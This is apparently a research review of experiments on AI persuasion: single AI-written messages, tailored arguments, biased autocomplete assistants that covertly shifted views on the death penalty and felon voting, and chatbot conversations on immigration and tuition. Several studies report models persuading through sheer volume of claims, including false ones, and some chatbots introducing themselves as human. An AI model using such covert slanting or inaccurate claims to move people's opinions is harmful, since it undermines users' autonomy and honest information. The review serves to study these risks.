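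These effects are about half as large as the 5.77 points in the later experiment. Asking for people's views beforehand probably accounts for some of the gap, but the 20 percent reduction that Jordan and colleagues found would only bring 5.77 down to 4.6. The rest could come from differences in the models or control groups, or from the later experiment's choice of persuadable issues, which probably makes its average too high for policies in general.

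In pooled results, AI and humans were also about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* covers 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. It includes the experiments by Bai and colleagues but not the 720-message experiment. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with an interval from about −1 to 2. About three-quarters of the variation between the results was due to real differences rather than chance.

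The meta-analysis also found that AI performed 0.49 standard deviations worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, after adjusting for the AI model and the subject. This estimate deserves little weight. Without those adjustments, the difference was 0.05 and not significant. All the GPT-3 comparisons used single messages, and all the Claude ones used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its single messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. With 12 results, no adjustment can reliably separate the effects of format, AI model and subject, and the meta-analysis warns that its combined statistical model may fit the data too closely.

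### Later models

GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now old models, so these results describe what was possible between 2022 and 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for a single message, but only for models not trained to persuade, and they said such training might raise it. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a much smaller model on persuasive arguments, and it outperformed its earlier version, which suggests that increasing a model's size is not the only way to make its text more persuasive. A newer model could therefore write more persuasive single messages even if the finding about size still holds.

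Research on newer models has focused on conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 19 models and 707 political issues. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the paper found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. This is a clear advance on earlier years, when AI and humans were about equally persuasive, but it doesn't show how far a single message from one of those models would move someone's view of the border.

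In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

In these single-message experiments, the topic closest to enforcement was deportation. None of them measured views on policing or the length of prison sentences.

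## Generic, tailored and interactive arguments about immigration

A campaign can use a language model to tailor a message to each reader, or let readers reply to the model, rather than send everyone the same text. In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested both approaches on immigration, using arguments written by GPT-4. Their 1,862 participants roughly matched the US census in gender, age and race, and included about as many Republicans as Democrats.

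The ideas behind tailored and interactive arguments come from established theories of persuasion. According to one, an argument works better when it fits the reader's traits, values or beliefs. According to the other, the elaboration likelihood model, people change their views more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument, as they may have to when they reply to it. These theories are difficult to test with human persuaders, because a person who adapts a message to someone also brings a social element that a generic message lacks. With a language model, researchers can vary one element and keep the rest of the survey the same.

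### Four ways of arguing

Participants first answered the three questions on border spending, the number of immigrants admitted and visa sponsorship. Each answer was on a seven-point scale, and a participant's score was the average of the three. Participants then gave their age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. The computer assigned them to one of six conditions, with just over 300 people in each.

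| Condition | What GPT-4 did | Did it know the participant's background? |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Wrote one message for the general public | No |
| Tailored message | Wrote one message for this participant | Yes |
| Six-turn argument | Gave reasons for the other side and answered replies | Yes |
| Six-turn motivational interview | Asked questions and reflected the answers back, without adding arguments | Yes |
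| Control message | Supplied a text about board games, the same for everyone | No |
| Control conversation | Chatted about board games for six turns | No |

Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique that helps people find reasons for change in their own experience. It might avoid the resistance people feel when someone argues with them. Argyle and colleagues expected it to work best, followed by the six-turn argument, the tailored message and the generic message.

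In the four persuasive conditions, GPT-4 argued against the participant's starting view. It wrote a new generic message for each person, so the quirks of individual texts average out. The two control groups gave similar answers, and the researchers combined them into a single baseline.

The fairest test of tailoring compares the tailored message with the generic one. The better test of interaction compares the six-turn argument with the tailored message, because GPT-4 had the participant's background information in both. Comparing the six-turn argument with the generic message would mix the effects of tailoring and interaction.

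### Checking the style and the arguments

Tailoring can change a message's arguments as well as its wording, so Argyle and colleagues compared the texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates so that similar texts get similar lists. They turned everything GPT-4 wrote to each participant into a list of 1,024 numbers, reduced each list to two numbers and plotted it as a dot. They coloured the dots by condition only afterwards, so the condition labels did not affect the dots' positions.

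The generic and tailored messages formed distinct but neighbouring groups, and the two kinds of conversation formed their own groups. Arguments for and against immigration were also separate, except in the motivational interviews.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, a related model, summarise each text's main argument in one sentence, and plotted the summaries in the same way. The conditions now overlapped heavily, and the summaries divided mainly by side of the debate. The researchers concluded that the conditions differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments.

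The first chart is good evidence that the different instructions produced different texts, but it doesn't show how they differed or whether the tailored messages suited their readers. The second chart makes it unlikely that the generic and tailored messages covered very different topics, such as the economy in one set and crime in the other.

But a one-sentence summary leaves out examples and secondary arguments, which may be what a model adapts to a reader. Reducing 1,024 numbers to two can also make different texts look alike. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce arguments in the motivational interviews, so an overlap between their summaries and those from the other conditions suggests that the summaries partly reflect the position GPT-4 was steering people towards.

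The charts also can't show who received which argument. Suppose half of the generic messages for more immigration are about the economy and half are about families, regardless of the reader's party. The tailored messages have the same mix, but every Republican gets the economic argument and every Democrat gets the one about families. The two sets of summaries would overlap perfectly, even though GPT-4 had chosen the argument to suit the reader. Comparing the summaries separately for each party would reveal this. Embeddings also don't measure how strong an argument is, since a good and a bad version of the same argument can have similar embeddings.

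### What changed and what did not

The persuasive texts moved people by about 0.05 to 0.08 units more than the control texts did. (This range also covers a second experiment, on teachers' political views in schools.) A participant could move by at most 2 units, from one end of the scale to the other, so the effects in percentage points are

0.05 / 2 = 2.5 points and 0.08 / 2 = 4 points

One step on a seven-point question is a sixth of the range, or 0.33 units, and moves the average of three questions by 0.11. An effect of 0.05 would therefore result if 45 in every 100 people moved one step on one of the three questions and nobody else moved. For an effect of 0.08, the number would be 72.

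The generic message, the tailored message and the six-turn argument had effects of similar size. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, produced no significant change in views on immigration. This doesn't show that it was worse than the other three, because the differences between the four approaches were generally not significant either.

Most of this evidence is about persuading people to favour more immigration. By the article's counts, about 73 percent of the people in the four persuasive conditions received the case for more immigration, because more participants started out favouring restriction than favouring immigration and the programming error gave all the neutral participants a text for more immigration. Only about 85 people per condition received the case for restriction, so the estimates for that side are much less precise. GPT-4 moved people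 with liberal views towards the conservative side less on immigration than on schools. Argyle and colleagues can't tell whether its arguments on immigration were weaker or people's views on it were firmer.

Participants also said how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. The effects on these answers were about as large as those on policy views. But participants knew only one position of this imaginary candidate, whereas in a real election they would also know the candidate's party.

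Participants' respect for their opponents on immigration hardly changed, and none of the four approaches raised it significantly. Respect was measured with four questions about whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worth listening to. The two kinds of conversation did raise it in the schools experiment, where GPT-4 often produced arguments for tolerance itself.

### How large a difference the study could have missed

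Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences between conditions of more than about 1.5 points. If "reliably" means the usual 80 percent chance of detection, the standard error of a difference is about 1.5 / 2.8 = 0.54 points, and the margin of error is about 1 point either way. If the study had found equal effects for tailored and generic messages, the data would rule out an advantage for tailoring of more than about 1 point, but if it had found tailored messages half a point more effective, an advantage of 1.5 points would still be possible.

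The effects are only about 3 points, so an extra 1.5 points would make a message 50 percent more persuasive, and the immigration study could have missed any smaller difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages, which on a base of 3 points is 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the two results are compatible. To detect a 1-point difference equally reliably, the immigration study would have needed 2.25 times as many people, or about 715 per condition.

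The study does count against large gains from these methods, at least with GPT-4, six turns and this kind of background information.

### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Noels and colleagues describe the evidence on political tailoring as mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from tailoring. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, concluded that it works. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, but have since corrected a key result. These studies tested different things.

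| Study | Subjects | Basis for tailoring | Outcome | Main comparison for tailored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Immigration, schools | Demographics and politics | Stance | Generic text |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Digital privacy, China sanctions, NATO, renewable energy | Demographics and politics | Stance | Generic text; text for the wrong reader |
| Matz and colleagues | Climate action, exercise, products, travel | Personality or moral values | Ratings, willingness to pay | Mostly text for a different kind of reader |
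| Simchon and colleagues | British political adverts | Openness to new experiences | Ratings | Text for a different kind of reader |
| Salvi and colleagues | 30 topics, including the death penalty and felon voting | Demographics and politics | Stance | Human opponent; GPT-4 without the information |

Only Argyle and colleagues measured the effect of tailoring on views about immigration, and only Salvi and colleagues included questions about punishment.

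The last column explains much of the disagreement. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write some messages for people with the participant's real characteristics and others for people with the wrong ones. Averaged over the four issues, and compared with no message, the effects were:

- generic message: 6.20 points
- message for the right reader: 4.83 points
- message for the wrong reader: 3.12 points

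Tailored messages were 1.71 points ahead of messages written for the wrong reader and 1.37 points behind the generic message, though either gap could be due to chance. The only clear difference was that generic messages beat those written for the wrong reader. A study without a generic message would have found only the tailored messages' lead. But a tailored text can beat a mismatched one simply because the mismatched one is poor, in which case a campaign would gain nothing by replacing its generic message with a tailored one.

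Most of the evidence from Matz and colleagues, and all of it from Simchon and colleagues, compares texts that fit the reader closely with texts that fit less well, so it doesn't show whether tailored texts persuade people more than generic ones. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compared tailored with generic adverts in their last study. People who saw a tailored advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one, but the difference for Nike trainers wasn't significant. Matz and colleagues didn't make this comparison for a political text.

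The apparent effect of tailoring also depends on the outcome measured. Matz and colleagues showed participants a speech on climate action that was about either fairness or loyalty. People rated the speech that suited their politics as more effective, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect on how much they would donate to the politician was 0.08, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.30. Neither measure shows whether anyone changed their mind about climate policy.

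Simchon and colleagues estimate that tailoring would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But in their simulation, people count as persuaded if they rate an advert above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale, whether or not they change their minds.

### Demographics or personality

In a published letter criticising Hackenburg and Margetts's study, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that GPT-4 hadn't tailored its messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected when tailoring relied on "simple sociodemographics" instead of rich psychological information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the tailoring was slight and that better methods might work. But they pointed out that party, race and age strongly shape political views, and that campaigns actually have this information.

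The first criticism has some support. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have had a crude idea of what, say, an older Democrat believes, and written stereotyped messages as a result. More information didn't clearly help, since each extra characteristic added an average of 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

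The immigration study can't resolve this disagreement, because Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-4 mainly demographic and political information. The case for psychological tailoring is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from studies of ratings and purchases. The studies that measured policy views tailored their messages using other information. A direct test would measure people's stance on immigration before and after they received a generic message, one that fits their own moral values or one that fits someone else's.

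Work from 2026 hasn't filled this gap. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech (2026)* examines how adequate and persuasive people find replies to harmful posts.

### Tailored debates and a correction

Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate online for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. The computer assigned the topic and the side. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

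GPT-4 raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81 percent, compared with human debaters, when it had the personal information. The increase was 22 percent and not significant when it did not. The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it (P = 0.04), which made the article one of the best pieces of evidence for tailoring.

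That result came from a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage as 49 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −3 to 128 percent (P = 0.07). If 50 people in 100 would agree with untailored GPT-4 after a debate, about 60 would agree with the tailored version, but the interval runs from 49 to 69. The estimate still favours tailoring, and the study was too small to rule out a large benefit, but it no longer shows that the personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

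The comparison with humans is also easy to misread because the study had no control group that skipped the debate. According to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the article, people who debated a human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent on the five-point scale. They may have persuaded themselves by arguing their assigned side. People who debated GPT-4 when it had personal information about them moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the 0.36-point gap therefore comes from people moving away from human opponents.

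*Tailored Truths* (2025) combined personalized arguments with invented statistics in its debates with GPT-style models, so a strong result wouldn't by itself show that tailoring works. The debate topics included lab-grown meat, space tourism and the minimum wage.

The debates provide almost no evidence about tailored arguments on punishment. The 30 topics included whether the death penalty should be legal and whether felons should regain the right to vote, but each of these topics had only five debates in which GPT-4 was given information about its opponent.

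## Texts written with AI help and views on the death penalty and felon voting

An autocomplete tool suggests endings for people's own sentences rather than presenting a finished argument. If the suggestions keep favouring one side, people may write an essay they wouldn't have written alone and then come to agree with it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this on the death penalty and felon voting in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They used a design that Jakesch and colleagues had applied to a milder question three years earlier.

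### The original design

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page. A third wrote alone. The others wrote with GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to praise social media for about half of these people and to criticise it for the rest. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the program sent GPT-3 the unfinished text with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad). A suggestion then appeared letter by letter, and the writer could accept it one word at a time. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to match the writer's view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Outside judges checked a sample and found that 86 percent of the complete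 suggested sentences argued for the intended side.

The assistant changed the essays more than it changed opinions. Five hundred people rated the essays sentence by sentence. By their ratings, people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone, and the average essay shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations. In the survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, against 35 percent of the control group, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 standard deviations the other way.

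Haste explains part of the effect on the essays. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted essays by 0.38 when people finished within 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. Some people in a hurry probably accepted sentences they didn't much believe, so an essay written with a slanted assistant can misrepresent its writer's opinion.

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before writing, because stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. The assistants had shifted these recalled views too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation, so any comparison between people who initially agreed with the assistant and people who didn't is approximate.

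### From social media to the death penalty

| Experiment | Participants | Model | Subject of the essay | Slant of the suggestions | Views recorded beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | GPT-3 | Social media | For or against, at random | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, first | 1,485 | GPT-3.5 | Standardized tests in education | For | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second | 1,097 | GPT-4 | Death penalty, felon voting, fracking or genetically modified organisms | One side per subject | Yes, weeks earlier |

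In the first experiment on standardized tests, people who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). According to Dolan, the survey also included unrelated questions to hide what the researchers were interested in.

The half-point effect is about 12 percent of the range from 1 to 5, around twice the average effect of the AI-written messages in the 720-message experiment. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, people spend longer on an essay than on reading 200 words, and many people may have weaker opinions about school tests than about the border.

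Only the second experiment covers punishment. Each participant wrote about one of the four subjects. Their views ended up closer to the assistant's position than they had been weeks earlier, while the control group's views didn't move. The long gap is a strength because people are less likely to stick to an answer they gave weeks ago. The control group also shows that the news hadn't shifted opinion in the meantime.

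On the death penalty, the suggestions took the lenient side, so a shift towards the assistant's position meant more opposition to executions. Dolan reports that the suggestions leaned liberal on some subjects and conservative on others, but neither that report nor Science News specifies which way they leaned on felon voting, so a shift on that subject could have been towards leniency or harshness.

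The suggestions leaned only one way on each topic, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions in favour of the death penalty would have worked equally well. Jakesch and colleagues tested both directions and found similar effects, but on a topic where few people had entrenched views and the control group was evenly split.

The news reports also don't give separate effects for the four subjects. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes a shift across all of them, which suggests that the death penalty wasn't an exception. About 274 people wrote on each subject. If a quarter of them were in the control group and people's changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, the effect for one subject would have a margin of error of about 0.27 points. That would be precise enough to detect a half-point shift on the death penalty, but not to tell whether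 it was larger or smaller than the shift on felon voting.

### Few people noticed, and warnings didn't help

About three-quarters of the people who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", so at most a quarter can have noticed the slant, and probably fewer, since some of the rest may have had no opinion. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the social media experiment, people who already shared the assistant's view were less likely to notice the slant. Ten percent of them thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of people who didn't share that view.

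In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. They expected the warning to help, because similar methods have had some success against misinformation. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift in participants' views.

This rules out a large benefit from these warnings, but not a small one. If the participants were evenly divided among a control group, a group with suggestions alone and two groups that also got a warning or an explanation, each group had about 274 people. Assuming the same spread of 1 point, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.17 points. The researchers could therefore have missed a warning that removed a third of a half-point effect.

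The failed warnings are also evidence against a demand effect, in which participants shift their answers mainly to please the researchers. Participants warned that the assistant was biased could guess that the researchers wanted them to resist it, so a wish to please should have moved them away from the assistant's position. In the social media experiment, only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

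### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30 percent of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, yet their views still ended up closer to the assistant's. Because people chose whether to accept suggestions, random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between this group and the control group.

The bias probably works against the result, though. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. Suppose half of all participants oppose standardized tests and average 2 out of 5, the other half support them and average 4, and the suggestions change nobody's mind. If 45 percent of the opponents and 15 percent of the supporters accept nothing, the people who accept nothing average

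(45 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 60 = 2.5

The control group averages 3, so these people would seem to have moved half a point away from an assistant that favours tests. The real participants were closer to the assistant's position than the control group was, which is some evidence that the suggestions affected them.

One possible reason is that people who reject a suggestion may still write about its topic. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment. They sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as addiction and misinformation. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied participants' odds of writing about it in their own words by 1.65. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have written about misinformation, that raises the number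 to about 29.

Some of this association may reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions. GPT-3 continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who had already started on bullying was more likely to get a suggestion about bullying. Random assignment gives firmer evidence of the assistant's effect on the essays as a whole, including accepted text. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

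The interviews show how this can happen without people feeling pressured. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another felt free of influence because they had rejected some suggestions. But writers were choosing among suggestions that mostly favored one side. On the death penalty, a suggestion about cruel punishment might lead someone who would have written about murder victims to write about cruelty instead.

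Two of the 19 said that suggestions they disagreed with made them want to argue back. If writing strengthens whatever view people write down, some participants may have moved away from the view the assistant suggested, and the average shift would not show this.

### Why writing might change the writer's mind

There are at least three explanations for the shift. The simplest is exposure, where people read the arguments in the suggestions and find some of them convincing. Another is self-persuasion, the idea that people find reasons more convincing when they have thought of them or put them into words themselves. The third is that people want to appear consistent, so someone who has just written that the death penalty is cruel would give a matching survey answer.

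In the first experiment, one group read a list of the model's arguments for standardized tests and then wrote an essay without autocomplete. Their views moved less than those of people who wrote with it, which suggests that exposure to the arguments alone did not cause the whole effect.

But autocomplete may also have exposed people to the arguments more than a list did. People can easily skim a list, while suggestions keep appearing where the writer is already looking. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds in an average session. A fairer test of exposure would have people watch a replay of someone else's session, with the same suggestions at the same pace, and write nothing themselves.

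Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that information explains the whole effect. They suggest that arguments would persuade people gradually, but their participants' essays leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, and the lean didn't grow. This is weaker evidence than the list, because suggestions could appear before a writer had finished the first sentence, and one good argument may be enough to decide which side an essay takes.

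The list can't separate self-persuasion from a wish to appear consistent. Autocomplete led people to write more one-sided essays, and under either explanation their opinions would shift to match. The people who accepted no suggestions are evidence against the simplest version of the consistency explanation, in which people answer the survey to match sentences they took from the AI. But they may still have written a more one-sided essay in their own words and then answered the survey to match it.

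The difference matters because an answer given for consistency's sake may not reflect a real change of mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. She listed cognitive dissonance, in which people consciously adjust the attitude they report to match what they wrote, and self-perception, in which they infer their views from what they wrote. A third possibility is biased scanning, in which writing makes one side's arguments easier to recall. If so, the effect should fade as people forget those arguments. The researchers measured views only in the short term, so an obvious next step would be to ask again after a month. They could also delete some of the essays unread and tell those participants so before the survey, which should weaken any wish to look consistent.

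### From the writer to the reader

An essay written with AI help can also influence people who never used the tool. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested this in Britain with assistants that were not told to favour a side. Writers rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it in only 23 percent of cases. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases.

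Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and the paragraphs themselves seemed 23.4 points more informative.

For Study 5, the persuasion experiment, the researchers used only paragraphs that a model had written from bullet points, and dropped those whose writers clearly preferred their own version. From the rest they chose the 200 pairs in which the two versions' ratings differed most and the 200 in which they differed least. In June 2026, 7,996 new readers each read five paragraphs on different subjects. Four were a human-written and an AI-assisted paragraph from each set, and the fifth was off-topic. Readers answered three questions about the relevant proposition before and after each paragraph.

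Overall, on a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position they argued than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points in pairs with very different ratings, and there was no detectable difference in pairs with similar ratings.

The researchers call the gap between the ratings "distortion", but a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the AI misstated the writer's opinion. The measure averages 20 ratings, including clarity, relevance and various emotions, and only some of them concern the writer's political position. A paragraph could count as highly distorted because the model explained the same opinion much better.

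The quality of the human paragraphs may also explain much of the pattern. AI assistance changed ratings most when a person's own writing was weak. For example, it raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unconfident, compared with 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Suppose every AI-assisted paragraph moves readers 6 points, a good human paragraph also moves them 6, and a poor one moves them 3. The AI-assisted paragraphs would then have a 3-point lead over the poor human paragraphs and no lead over the good ones, although they were equally persuasive in both comparisons. Comparing each kind of paragraph with the off-topic one would show whether this happened.

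The researchers conclude that the extra persuasion comes from AI that distorts, rather than from AI assistance in general. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of distortion at random. It does show that people who give a chatbot bullet points get, on average, a slightly more persuasive paragraph than they would have written themselves.

The 100 propositions covered immigration, healthcare, climate policy and civil liberties, among other subjects. The article doesn't mention punishment among its examples, and it gives no results for individual subjects. We could learn little from a single proposition on immigration anyway. If the readings were spread evenly, with about 160 of each kind per proposition, and changes in stance have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the AI's lead for one proposition would be about 3.3 points,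 more than twice the average lead.

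## Conversations with chatbots about immigration and punishment

A chatbot can answer an objection that a fixed text would have missed, and a person discussing immigration with it may put reasons into words, as the essay writers did. Most conversations are also longer than a single message and take more time. Any of this could change the person's mind, so a conversation is a good test of how a chatbot can affect opinions but a weak test of any particular argument.

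Random assignment also controls less in a chatbot experiment than in one with fixed texts, such as the 720-message experiment, where it determined which message each person read. With a chatbot, it determines only the model's instructions, and the model's replies depend partly on what the participant types. Two people in the same group may therefore read quite different arguments, perhaps because one of them was already wavering.

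### How much length and speed matter

The best evidence on length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its attitude experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

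| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

In another condition, the AI's messages were about as short and slow as the debaters' own. They averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds, whereas the unrestricted AI sent 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Length and speed therefore account for about 30 percent of the AI's effect (4.2 of 13.9 points).

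The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from 37 to about 12. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. It predicted the effect better than the number of words did, but the researchers didn't vary the two separately, so we can't be sure which matters more.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had already found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

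Conversations were also more persuasive than single messages in that earlier study, but the immigration experiment by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage. Any advantage may come partly from the extra words and facts in a conversation rather than from the chance to reply.

The debaters chose the ten British issues because they expected to argue them well. The results are therefore useful for comparing conversations with each other, but they are a poor guide to how much a chatbot would change Americans' views on deportation or prison.

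### In-state tuition: a chatbot and a teacher's video

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* describes two experiments in which chatbots argued the lenient position that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had instructions, based on training materials for political canvassers, to use simple language, listen, acknowledge people's feelings and answer likely objections. A second group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had worked well in an earlier study.

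The table gives the average effect on the survey's three questions, in points on the five-point scale and as a share of its range.

| | Immediate effect | Effect after five weeks | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 (9.1 percent of the range) | 0.206 (5.2 percent) | 57 percent |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 (8.7 percent) | 0.196 (4.9 percent) | 56 percent |

The 57 percent figure is imprecise. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 37 to 76 percent. But the effect after five weeks is more than six standard errors from zero, so the effect clearly outlasted the survey.

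The effect probably continued to fade. In the British experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points among people who answered again five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. The gap of 0.014 points has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the chatbot could have been ahead by as much as 1.7 percent of the range or behind by as much as 1 percent. Their arguments may not have been equally good, because the video told a personal story while the chatbot exchange was written, and a weaker argument in a more engaging format could produce the same result. Half of the chatbots introduced themselves as human and half as AI, which made no detectable difference.

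In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet faced campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. On average across the three issues, the advertisements were ahead by 0.059 points, or 1.5 percent of the range, and the two did equally well at increasing the share of people on their side. (The researchers also estimated the cost per persuaded voter, which depends on how hard it is to get people to chat at all.)

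### Newer models and a campaign advertisement

Chen and colleagues studied in-state tuition again in August 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. This was the first of two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds.

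All four models had a larger effect than the advertisement, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok to 22.4 for Claude. Chance is very unlikely to explain the lead, but the newer chatbots also wrote much more than the older ones.

| Experiment | Median words from the chatbot | Median words from the participant |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 article, first experiment | 258 | 98.5 |
| 2025 article, second experiment | 281 | 89 |
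| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 614 | 68 |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | 757 | 68 |

At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the advertisement would contain 75 to 150 words, so the chatbots had at least four times as many words to work with. Participants also typed less than in the older experiments. In the last one they contributed only about 8 percent of the words, which makes the conversation closer to a long text with interruptions than to a discussion between equals.

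The instructions had changed too. Half of the newer chatbots were simply asked to persuade, and the other half were told to persuade with information. Because the models, instructions and length all differ between the 2025 and 2026 articles, we can't attribute the improvement to better models alone. We can be more confident that people who chatted with one of these models changed their views more than people who watched the advertisement.

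The instruction to use information didn't help on tuition. Its effect was 19.6 points, against 21.0 for the plain request, and chance could easily explain the difference. This is surprising because the *Levers* study had found the same instruction 2.26 points more effective than a plain one. The instruction's effect may depend on the model. In the second experiment, averaged over tuition and the minimum wage, the instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points, while Claude's rose from 17.4 to 20.3.

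### Tuition argued both ways

In the second experiment, from November 2025, 6,157 people took part and the chatbots argued against each participant's starting view on in-state tuition. The models complied almost every time, although Claude once declined to persuade and discussed both sides instead.

Chen and colleagues report an average effect for tuition across the two directions and its standard error, which we can use to estimate the separate effects. When an average of this kind combines just two results that are far apart, its standard error is about half the distance between them. Claude's average is 19.3 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the two effects are roughly 19.3 + 12.1 = 31 and 19.3 − 12.1 = 7 points.

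| Model | Average of both directions | Standard error | For in-state tuition (estimated) | Against in-state tuition (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 12.1 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 23 | 9 |
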